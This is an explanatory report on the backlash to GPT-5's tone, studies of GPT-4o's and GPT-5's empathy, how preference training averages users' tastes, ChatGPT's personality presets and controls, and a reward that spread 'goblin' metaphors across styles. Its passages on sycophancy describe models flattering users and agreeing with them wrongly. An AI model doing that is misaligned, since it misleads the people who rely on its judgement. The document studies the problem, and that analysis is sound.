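Many people disliked GPT-5's tone. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes one user who compared the model to an "overworked secretary" and another who wrote of having lost "my only friend overnight". Others wanted a livelier writing partner. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are still fuming about GPT-5’s downgrades* quotes one who found GPT-5 "creatively and emotionally flat" and added, "I’m not asking it to be my friend".

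The answers also seemed shorter. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reported that one of the most popular Reddit posts complained of "short replies that are insufficient", and that some users suspected OpenAI of shortening answers to save money. A short answer can seem curt even if its wording is friendly, so complaints about length are hard to separate from complaints about tone.

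Part of the router also failed on launch day. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for much of the day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* describes users posting GPT-5's basic mistakes, including a wrong answer to 5.9 = *x* + 5.11 (the correct answer is 0.79). Some people who found GPT-5 dull or careless may have been using a weaker model than OpenAI intended.

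Even a working router could make ChatGPT less predictable, because similar questions might go to different models. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman he believed GPT-5 sometimes split a query between models and combined answers that didn't quite agree, though he couldn't confirm it. OpenAI was training the router partly on which answers users preferred and when they switched models, so users' approval could influence which model answered them as well as how each model wrote.

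Paying subscribers also complained about usage limits, and one reported reaching the limit within an hour. Once people ran out of messages, a smaller "mini" model answered instead, which could have made the answers worse again. Altman doubled the GPT-5 limits for Plus subscribers, and OpenAI then allowed them 3,000 messages a week to the reasoning model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* notes that OpenAI called this increase temporary.

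Some people mainly missed a way of working with GPT-4o. One user who brainstormed in a disorderly way said GPT-4o could explore one idea, then another, and connect them, while GPT-5 got stuck on the first, though the user thought GPT-5's more linear reasoning was fine for mathematics or engineering. A Reddit user quoted by Willison had relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, role-play and "emotional nuance", and said the change affected their ability to work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes these professional losses from personal ones. Its example of a personal loss is a post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression.

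Finally, OpenAI had taken away users' choice of model. One subscriber objected to being in "a forced A/B test with no way out". This complaint would have made sense even if GPT-5 had been warmer than GPT-4o, because people can resent losing a familiar tool without thinking the new one is worse.

These causes make the backlash a poor measure of how many people wanted more warmth. A subscriber who asked for GPT-4o back might have missed its jokes, its longer answers, its help with a half-finished novel or simply the menu for choosing models. Restoring GPT-4o satisfied all of those wishes. OpenAI also fixed the router on August 8, restored the menu and raised limits by August 12, and introduced the new tone on August 15. Even if complaints fell afterward, nobody could say how much of the fall was due to the new tone.

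### A blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5

Surge AI, which sells human ratings and training data to AI developers, ran a test that excluded several of these causes. It asked 490 paid evaluators to write messages on subjects where personality matters, such as venting, casual conversation and sensitive life advice. The ChatGPT versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 each answered every message, and the evaluators didn't know which was which. Surge AI used OpenAI's developer interface, so ChatGPT's router, usage limits and missing menu could not affect the result.

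In 850 conversations, the evaluators preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time, with 9% ties. The gap is small, though Surge AI called it a clear preference. If people had no preference between the models, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time, even treating the roughly 774 conversations with a winner as independent.

The ratings of particular qualities differed more. Evaluators found some problem with sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers but only 2% of GPT-5's. These ratings, made by people instead of an automated grader, independently support OpenAI's claim that it had reduced flattery. The evaluators also found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent and less robotic, partly because of its casual phrasing and emojis, though they marked more than half of both models' answers as robotic.

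GPT-5 did better at asking follow-up questions. Some evaluators felt that GPT-4o's answers seemed meant to end the conversation after one reply, while GPT-5 invited them to continue, though often with the same offer to draft something.

People wanted different kinds of answers even to similar questions. One evaluator, frustrated about dating, wanted practical advice and disliked GPT-4o's assurance that they were "worthy of love, just as you are". Another found GPT-5's advice useful and logical, but felt that GPT-4o had noticed the vulnerability in their message and answered like a friend. When someone only wanted to vent, GPT-5's bulleted solutions could seem badly out of place.

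The test covered only personal subjects, where GPT-4o's manner might help it most, so it provides little evidence of how people wanted ChatGPT to discuss practical subjects such as spreadsheets. It also can't measure the loss felt by someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year. But if GPT-5's tone alone had driven the backlash, one might expect a much more lopsided result.

### Did the newer models show less empathy?

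A second study, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), used an AI judge to compare GPT-4o with two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and found no loss of empathy. It came out in March 2026, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o a second time.

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations for the study, each with ten messages from an imaginary user. Eight were about mental health, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. The other six were about companionship, with users such as a lonely retiree, a teenager who wanted an AI friend and a user who tried to manipulate the model. The messages began with a disclosure, then pressed for advice, tested the user's attachment to the chatbot and moved toward a resolution.

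Running each conversation five times with each model produced 210 conversations and 2,100 answers. An AI judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier messages into account. Empathy meant recognizing, reflecting and validating the user's emotional state. In the table, the *p*-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the models were the same.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | *p* |
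|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | < 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Keeping suitable boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

The empathy scores were almost equal, with the newer models slightly ahead. In the mental health conversations alone, their lead was statistically significant but still only about a tenth of a point.

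The models differed more in how they handled danger. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third answers, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o was better at avoiding unsafe advice, scoring 9.68 in the conversation about panic attacks against GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

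Keeman and Keeman concluded that users had mistaken a change in safety behavior for a loss of empathy. Their study is weak evidence for that because it tested GPT-5-mini, the smaller model that took over when ChatGPT users reached their limits, rather than the GPT-5 that people were complaining about. The researchers also used the model through the developer interface, without ChatGPT's system prompt.

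They also gave every model a prompt that included the words "Be warm". They wanted to measure default behavior, but this instruction could hide the difference users had noticed, because models that differ in warmth by default may be equally warm when told to be. Pulipaka and colleagues' results show that such an instruction can matter a great deal.

The scoring had problems too. The judge was a commercial product made by the first author's company, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human experts. All three models had a median empathy score of 9, which left little room for any model to score higher than the others. The imaginary users followed a script, so they could not react to a cold answer by saying less or leaving.

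The result is evidence against a strong version of the complaint, that the newer models could no longer respond with empathy. It doesn't show that GPT-5 felt as warm as GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

### How a model can score well on empathy and still seem cold

Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that they didn't get a job after three interviews. One model replies, "That's disappointing, especially after putting in so much time." Another writes, "Ugh, THREE interviews?? I'm so mad for you 💔". Both replies recognize and validate the feeling, so a judge following Keeman and Keeman's definition might score them equally, but someone used to the second could easily find the first cold.

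The researchers cite work by Welivita and Pu that supports this distinction. People rated GPT-4's answers about 31% more empathetic than human ones, but the answers relied more on flattery, emojis and general reassurance than on a deeper understanding of the other person. OpenAI had tried to reduce these habits in GPT-5. If users take them for empathy, a model with fewer of them will seem less empathetic even when it understands just as well.

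Keeman and Keeman base their own explanation on the peak-end rule in psychology, according to which people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. GPT-4o's scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, so it may have given a few unusually moving answers that people remembered, while GPT-5-mini was consistently good but never surprising.

This is possible, but the study offers little support for it. GPT-4o's scores varied much more than GPT-5-mini's for recognizing crises, with standard deviations of 2.26 and 1.03, but only slightly more for empathy, at 0.73 and 0.63. The empathy scores for o4-mini varied even more, at 0.81, yet users didn't become as attached to it. Keeman and Keeman reply that ordinary users rarely talked to o4-mini, which may be right, but their study included no users, so they couldn't test what people remembered.

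They also suggest that GPT-4o's caution felt like care. When a model tells people to ask a doctor before stopping a medicine, some may feel that it takes their situation seriously, while others may feel brushed off.

Familiarity with GPT-4o could alone explain some of GPT-5's apparent coldness. Users had spent months learning what GPT-4o was like and adjusting their messages to it, so a new model would have seemed strange at first. They also had no chance to try the two side by side before OpenAI made the switch.

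### Altman's reading of the episode

Altman thought OpenAI had underestimated people's attachment to particular models. He wrote on X that it felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier kinds of technology, and that suddenly removing models people depended on for work had been a mistake. At a dinner with reporters the following week, he said, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout." He added that OpenAI had learned what it meant to upgrade a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day.

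Altman told the reporters that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. But ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, so even 0.1% would be 700,000 people.

Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison summarized, called changing ChatGPT's behavior ethically complicated. ChatGPT should be more careful when people ask it for life advice, but someone who already relies on it for that advice could suffer if it changes without warning. Platformer proposed giving people at least several months to move from one model to another, except where keeping the old one risked catastrophic harm.

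Advance notice would have helped with the disrupted work and the sudden loss, but not with the disagreement over tone. Altman wanted to address that by giving users more control. He wrote that a lesson of the launch was the need for "more per-user customization of model personality". BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes a post he wrote when OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5, in which he said customization was still the "real solution".

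Customization would let Valorian have terse answers and someone else have a chatty companion. It would help less with sycophancy, since the people most drawn to constant agreement might also choose it. OpenAI was already trying to let users choose a tone without making flattery an option. It had launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities and said that all of them met its internal standard for sycophancy.

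## One default for different tastes, and the presets and sliders that followed

OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, which pleased some users and annoyed others. Altman concluded that people needed more control over ChatGPT's personality. The data OpenAI trains on contains the same disagreement, because it comes from many people with different tastes choosing between answers. Training turns their choices into one default personality, and the usual method favors what most of them choose, even if the minority has stronger preferences. To address this, OpenAI offered a menu of presets and later added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis.

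### How training turns many tastes into one score

Suppose raters compare warm answers with plain ones, and the warm ones win 60% of the time. A reward model has to turn this result into scores. The most common method uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on *d*, the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* = *u*(A) − *u*(B)

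If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices, so a 60% win rate becomes a lead of about 0.41.

That lead could mean that everyone slightly prefers warmth but sometimes wavers, or that 60% of people always choose the warm answer and 40% always choose the plain one. Both would produce the same scores. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so it pushes the model toward warmth for everyone, including people who never chose it.

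Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the rater is or what they were trying to do. They proved that with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, so real training only approximates the result.

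The Borda count picks the majority's favorite when there are two styles, but can pick a compromise when there are three or more. In an invented example, 55 of 100 users rank chatty answers first, then moderate, then terse. The other 45 rank moderate answers first, then terse, then chatty. The table shows how often each style wins.

| Style | Against chatty | Against moderate | Against terse | Average |
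|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Moderate | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Terse | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Most users prefer chatty answers to moderate or terse ones, but moderate answers score highest because everyone prefers them to terse ones. If the company had never tested terse answers, chatty ones would have won. So the default can depend on which answers the company compares, as well as on what users like.

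Users can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55 chatty fans pretended to prefer terse answers to moderate ones, the moderate style's average would fall to 45%, and chatty would win with 55%. A ChatGPT user who wanted an old model back could similarly give a thumbs-down to good answers from the new one, though one person's ratings would have little effect.

### Why a vote can miss what people care about

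A vote also doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose 60 users prefer a warm style and each gain 1 unit of satisfaction if they get it. Another 40 prefer a plain style and each gain 3 units if they get it. Nobody gains anything from the style they like less.

| Arrangement | Warm fans gain | Plain fans gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm for everyone | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Plain for everyone | 0 | 120 | 120 |
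| Everyone chooses | 60 | 120 | 180 |

People vote 60 to 40 for a warm default, but a plain default would do twice as much good. Letting people choose would be better than either.

The vote would still be 60 to 40 if fans of the plain style cared a tenth as much or ten times as much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover each option's average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. A company would need other evidence, such as how much effort people put into changing the style or whether they cancel subscriptions. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether one person's 3 units were three times another's 1.

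The paper gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Their ratings train the chatbot to mention the grants less. This makes it slightly more useful to most students, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

Majority preferences can be a reasonable guide. If people's disagreements are similar random noise for every answer, Bradley–Terry training generally ranks the answers by their average benefit. That assumption might roughly hold for small differences in clarity, but it fits poorly when one group reliably likes emojis and another reliably hates them. Giving strong preferences more weight is also risky, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. The users with the strongest feelings about ChatGPT's manner might include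 some who had come to depend on its flattery.

They also propose detecting disagreement with distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that half the raters love and half hate should get a wide range, while one that everybody finds acceptable should get a narrow one. They tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. When they trained on each kind of judgment separately, one version of the method attributed 89% and 77% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves. The figure fell to 53% when they mixed the two, a sign that something hidden was affecting the choices. In principle, a developer could use the same method to find which features of style most need a setting.

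A model can get some idea of a user's tastes from how the person writes. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) examined 115 active users of Chatbot Arena and found consistent differences in their tone and formality. Some wrote complete sentences, while others typed keywords as if using a search engine. A model could use these differences to adjust its style, but people don't always want replies in the style they write in. For example, someone who types in lowercase slang may still want a serious answer about a mortgage.

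### How much do tastes differ?

Surge AI's evaluators split almost evenly between GPT-4o and GPT-5, even though they judged only personal conversations. But an even split doesn't show whether each person has a steady preference. To find out, researchers need to know which choices each person made, and many preference datasets don't record this. For example, Anthropic's widely used data on helpfulness and harmlessness combines the choices of 115 people without identifying who made each one.

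*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants came from many countries and described how they wanted AI models to behave. But half of them had six conversations or fewer, and only one person rated each set of answers. A difference between two people's ratings might therefore come from the subjects they chose to discuss.

Researchers at Meta collected more data per person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median participant had 26 conversations. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers.

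The team also surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or writing help, and chose among four answers to each. Most sets included answers written to reflect opposite values. Some contrasted religion and tradition with a secular outlook, and others contrasted security with self-expression.

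Most people's choices averaged near the middle, but every country had many people in each corner of the range. A separate default for each country would therefore leave many people with a style they didn't want. The team then gave the same requests to 21 AI models. The models' English answers clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

The survey measured values more than manner, but the two can overlap. In one of the researchers' examples, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. The two replies could be equally warm, so a warmth control wouldn't help much.

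Uniform answers also make it harder to learn what people want. Developers usually learn this by asking a model for several answers to the same question and having people choose among them. If every answer is secular, nobody can choose a religious one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that sets of four answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. When they instead told a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%.

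Deliberately varying the answers made a large difference to training. Models trained towards each set of values on answers drawn in the usual way beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied answers from a single model, the figure rose to about 70% to 90%. An AI model did the judging. ChatGPT's developers may already vary their candidate answers.

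Studies of chatbot manner suggest that the task matters too. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a paper on how AI assistants remember people's preferences, reviews several. In one study, people looked at screenshots of chatbots and found a formal one more appropriate only when it asked about their medical history. In another, people who could set a chatbot's formality chose, on average, a level between informal and moderately formal. Personality did not predict how long people wanted answers to be, so a short personality quiz might be a poor way to choose someone's default.

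The review found that people who read a chatbot's dialogue thought it more caring when it expressed sympathy, but it found no such overall effect among people who talked to a live chatbot. Evaluators who compare finished answers may therefore rate a friendly manner more highly than users would.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, a post from the day GPT-5.1 came out, that some users wanted very direct, neutral answers and others wanted empathy and conversation. She added that the company's research suggested most people wanted both at different times. They wanted one assistant rather than several characters, and they wanted it to be more empathetic about health or relationships and more direct when searching or writing copy. A single setting for all of a person's conversations can't do this unless the model also adjusts to the subject.

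### From four presets to eight styles

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 with four optional personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI described the default as "clear, neutral, and adaptable". The presets didn't work in voice mode, and until November, changing the personality affected only new conversations, not existing ones.

On November 12, OpenAI renamed the presets and added three more. In its GPT-5.1 announcement, OpenAI wrote that people had "strong and varied preferences" and that it had based the new options on how they tended to steer the model.

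| August 2025 | November 2025 | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | Balanced |
| Listener | Friendly | Warm and chatty |
| Robot | Efficient | Concise and plain |
| Nerd | Nerdy | Exploratory and enthusiastic |
| Cynic | Cynical | Sarcastic and dry |
| – | Professional | Polished and precise |
| – | Candid | Direct and encouraging |
| – | Quirky | Playful and imaginative |

Simo acknowledged that eight styles could not cover everyone but wrote that many people preferred a simple, guided choice to a long list of settings. People who wanted finer control could write custom instructions.

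OpenAI says on its help page that a preset changes how ChatGPT communicates, but not what it can do or the safety rules it follows. Code, résumés and similar work should suit the task, and shouldn't sound chatty even if the user has chosen Friendly. In languages with formal and informal verb forms, Professional uses the forms suitable for a workplace.

The page gives sample answers in each style. In one example, a person whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks if they are overthinking it. The Efficient answer begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly answer says "Probably", then adds that this is "not a moral failing". Both explain that an hour without a reply means little, so they differ in tone but give much the same advice.

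A preset works at least partly through standing instructions. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for developers, compares the presets to a personality that a developer describes in a prompt. OpenAI later published part of the system prompt for the Nerdy preset and disclosed that it had also trained the model in that style with a reward signal. It has given much less detail about the other presets.

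### Controls for single traits

A preset bundles several traits. Someone might like Friendly's tone but not its chattiness, or want ordinary answers without emojis. In November 2025, OpenAI began letting a limited number of users test controls for individual traits, and released them on December 19. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes what each control should do.

| Control | More | Less |
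|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Kinder, friendlier and more sincere | More emotionally neutral |
| Enthusiasm | More excitement and curiosity | Calmer and more objective |
| Headers and lists | More headers, lists and tables where they help | More ordinary paragraphs |
| Emojis | Slightly more | Few in casual replies and none in informational ones |

A less warm or less enthusiastic answer is supposed to be just as long and complete. This separates tone from length, whereas many complaints about GPT-5 had combined its tone with its short answers.

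Even the emoji control's lowest setting allows a few emoji in casual conversation, so users who want none still have to write a custom instruction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* complained that the controls were not true sliders, since each had only three positions: more, default and less.

OpenAI has not explained in detail how the controls work. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, they probably extend custom instructions. In that case, choosing "less" warmth would add a sentence or two to the instructions the model receives before each conversation, without changing the model itself.

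"More" and "less" are also relative to a default that OpenAI can change. On January 22, 2026, it rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the default more conversational and, according to OpenAI, better at adapting its tone to the context. This was closer to what Simo had said people wanted, because a model that adapts well can be warm about a breakup and brief about a spreadsheet without the user changing any settings. But the change applied to everyone who had not chosen another style, and 19 days later OpenAI released another update that made the model more "measured and grounded".

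### How many people change the default?

A choice of styles helps only the people who use it, and OpenAI has published little about how many do. In its account of the Nerdy preset, OpenAI reported that the style produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses. The share of users could be higher or lower, and Nerdy was probably not the most popular preset. The figure also doesn't show how many people used the other six presets, wrote custom instructions or adjusted single traits.

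The default still matters a great deal when few people change it. In the earlier example, free choice produced 180 units because all 100 users got the style they wanted. If ChatGPT is warm by default and only 10% of the users who prefer a plain style switch, the total is 72. If it is plain by default and 10% of the users who prefer a warm style switch, the total is 126.

People with strong preferences have more reason to look through the settings, which favors the warm default. But if 10% of the warm fans would switch away from a plain default, more than 55% of the plain fans would have to switch away from a warm one for the warm default to do better. Some of the people who care most may not know the settings exist, and others may blame the model and leave.

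OpenAI tried to make switching easier by having ChatGPT offer to update a user's settings when the user repeatedly asked for a certain tone, so that people didn't have to search a menu. OpenAI can also learn more from a saved setting than from a single thumbs-up, because a person who keeps a setting for months has shown a fairly stable preference.

### Do the models follow the settings?

Users on OpenAI's forum had complained in early 2025 that instructions against emojis and bold text soon stopped working. Simo confirmed that custom instructions had been unreliable. ChatGPT might keep using em dashes after a user told it not to, or lose a personality as a conversation went on.

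OpenAI said GPT-5.1 followed such instructions more reliably. In its demonstration, a user told each model to answer every message in six words, then asked where to travel that summer. GPT-5 suggested Japan in six words but then added several more sentences. GPT-5.1 Instant kept every answer to six words, though it did so by listing places and then explaining its choice with "Scenery culture cuisine climate friendly locals." The announcement gives no success rate, and one favorable example doesn't show how often the model follows such instructions.

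OpenAI's sample answers for the presets suggest that ChatGPT can follow some styles more easily than others. Efficient is consistently terse, and it skips the introduction in two of the three coding examples. Professional is supposed to be formal, but some of its lines would suit Quirky better. Its answer about how to spend a rainy day begins, "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed here", and its answer about whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket includes a warning not to expect "a furry little Serena Williams".

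Settings can also conflict. According to OpenAI, saved memories, custom instructions and requests during a conversation can weaken or override a preset. A person who once asked ChatGPT to be serious for a work project might later choose Quirky and wonder why it tells no jokes. This priority makes sense because a specific request is usually a better guide to what someone wants than a general style. But it also makes it hard for users to tell whether a setting has failed or something else has overridden it.

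### Can a style that someone chooses still harm them?

Simo thought it could. Personalization would not help people if ChatGPT only told them what they wanted to hear or reinforced their existing views. Simo joked that people who could edit their spouses might be tempted to make them always agree, which would clearly be a bad idea. OpenAI therefore had to decide where to limit customization, which Simo described as one of the central questions in building it.

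OpenAI's controls let users choose more warmth but not more agreement. This distinction is sensible because agreement caused the harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, whatever the tone. Efficient could still produce a terse answer that wrongly takes the user's side, and Friendly could produce a kind one that tells them to apologize.

In practice, the two are harder to separate. In Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's experiments, even a system prompt asking for warmth often reduced accuracy somewhat, and the models trained to be warm lost the most accuracy with sad users. If lonely or unhappy people are more likely to turn up the warmth, the setting might reduce accuracy most for the people whom bad advice would harm most. Nobody appears to have tested whether ChatGPT's warmth control has this effect. If it does, OpenAI could try asking for accuracy as well as warmth in the instructions behind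 the control, as Pulipaka and colleagues did in their combined prompt.

Attachment is another possible harm. Simo described cases where ChatGPT displaces real relationships or responsibilities as extremely rare but serious. Some readers worried more about paternalism. One who replied to the post saw ChatGPT as something like a friend, said it had helped them recover from psychological abuse, and argued that having a reliable source of comfort left them with more patience for other people. This reader wanted adults to decide for themselves how to relate to ChatGPT. Another wanted tools to be consistent and preferred to get pushback from humans, and thought a model's disagreement could become paternalistic when someone was trying to get something done.

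Both readers have a point about tone, since users are the best judges of what they enjoy. They are less able to judge whether an answer is biased in their favor. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic model objective, so they could hardly have used a setting to correct its bias. It is therefore reasonable for OpenAI to let people choose how friendly ChatGPT is while applying the same standard of honesty to every style.

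### The Nerdy preset and the goblins

Presets can also affect people who never choose them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) explains how training for the Nerdy style led ChatGPT to talk about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain it. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers and asked the team to check for them too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words usually appeared in metaphors, such as a "little goblin" in an otherwise ordinary answer. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

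Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI investigated again and found that they were concentrated in conversations with users who had selected Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

The preset's system prompt was part of the reason. It told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. None of the published lines mention goblins, though a model writing in this style might well mention them.

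OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had unintentionally been rewarding the model for using them. A small bias toward bold text or lists can grow during training in a similar way.

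The reward explained why Nerdy used the words so often, but not why goblins appeared in other styles, since OpenAI had applied it only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt. As mentions rose in the Nerdy style, they rose by almost the same proportion in other styles.

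All the presets use the same underlying model, and reinforcement learning changes that model's weights. A habit that training strengthens in one style can therefore appear in another, much as a comedian's stage voice might slip into an ordinary conversation. OpenAI described how the process can then feed itself:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
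3. The model uses the word more often in new answers.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

The fourth step matters most for other users, because once an answer with a goblin becomes a training example, a model can learn the habit from it without the Nerdy prompt or its reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that the model habitually mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though its mentions of frogs were usually justified.

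OpenAI has strong evidence that the Nerdy reward favored these words, but less direct evidence that Nerdy training caused them to spread. It did not report training a second model without the reward to see whether mentions of goblins disappeared, so something else in the training could partly explain the parallel rise in both conditions. OpenAI also allowed that the habit might have begun before GPT-5.1. Still, the reward, the parallel rise and the contaminated examples fit together well, and OpenAI wrote that they suggested transfer from the Nerdy training.

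Goblins are harmless, and some people enjoyed them, but the same process could spread a more serious habit. If a reward for a friendly preset slightly favored agreeing with users, the model might become more agreeable even for people who had chosen Candid. A developer who tested only the new preset would miss this, so they would also have to check whether the other styles had changed.

Using only a system prompt would be safer in this respect, because it affects only the conversations that include it. But a model may follow a prompt less consistently than a style learned in training, and users had already complained about personalities that faded during long conversations. OpenAI could also keep the reward but remove examples in a preset's style from the default's training data.

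OpenAI retired Nerdy on March 17, 2026 and moved its users to the default. In that day's release note, OpenAI said the change would "simplify options and improve response quality" but did not mention goblins. People who had liked the style lost it and did not learn about the problem until six weeks later. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the retirement. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered those words out of its training data.

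These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy preset, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after the preset's removal. Employees noticed the habit immediately when they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. The company also published a command that removes the instruction, for Codex users who like the goblins.

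## GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 and what the protesters wanted

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users in August 2025, but in September users learned that ChatGPT could switch them to another model during an emotional conversation, even if they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. The campaign to save it became known as Keep4o, after its hashtag on X. Two studies of the campaign's posts found a great deal of attachment and grief, but also demands that had little to do with warmth, such as better explanations from OpenAI and more say over which model people use.

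### Switching models in sensitive conversations

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that its router would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". In a September 27 post, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might "switch mid-chat" to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) quotes both statements.

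OpenAI gave signs of acute distress as an example of what made a conversation sensitive. On October 3, it wrote that an updated GPT-5 Instant now handled sensitive conversations as well as the reasoning model did, and replied faster. ChatGPT would therefore send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had selected a model without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

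The switching affected the users most attached to GPT-4o more than anyone. A person who had chosen it for its warmth might describe a miserable day and get a reply from a model they had avoided. But OpenAI had a safety reason for the switching. The October version of GPT-5 did far better than the August version on the company's tests for delusions and emotional reliance.

The release note doesn't give the number of conversations that ChatGPT switched to another model, or how often it mistook ordinary sadness for danger. Even an accurate detector could make many such mistakes. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 conversations involve acute distress, and the detector catches 45 of them but also flags 5% of the others. ChatGPT would then switch about 540 conversations, and only one in twelve of those would involve acute distress. OpenAI might accept this because missing a crisis is much worse than making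 an unwanted change of model, but the users switched by mistake would still have reason to complain.

On October 27, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which says the assistant shouldn't encourage isolation or emotional reliance. It applies even if a user sees the assistant as a kind of companion, and its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. OpenAI gave the section the highest level of authority, so users can ask for a warmer tone but can't override the rule against encouraging dependence on ChatGPT.

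### The notice of January 29

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, along with several other models. It said it had restored GPT-4o in August because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred the model's style and warmth. OpenAI said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now choose the Friendly preset or adjust warmth and enthusiasm, so OpenAI considered the necessary improvements in place.

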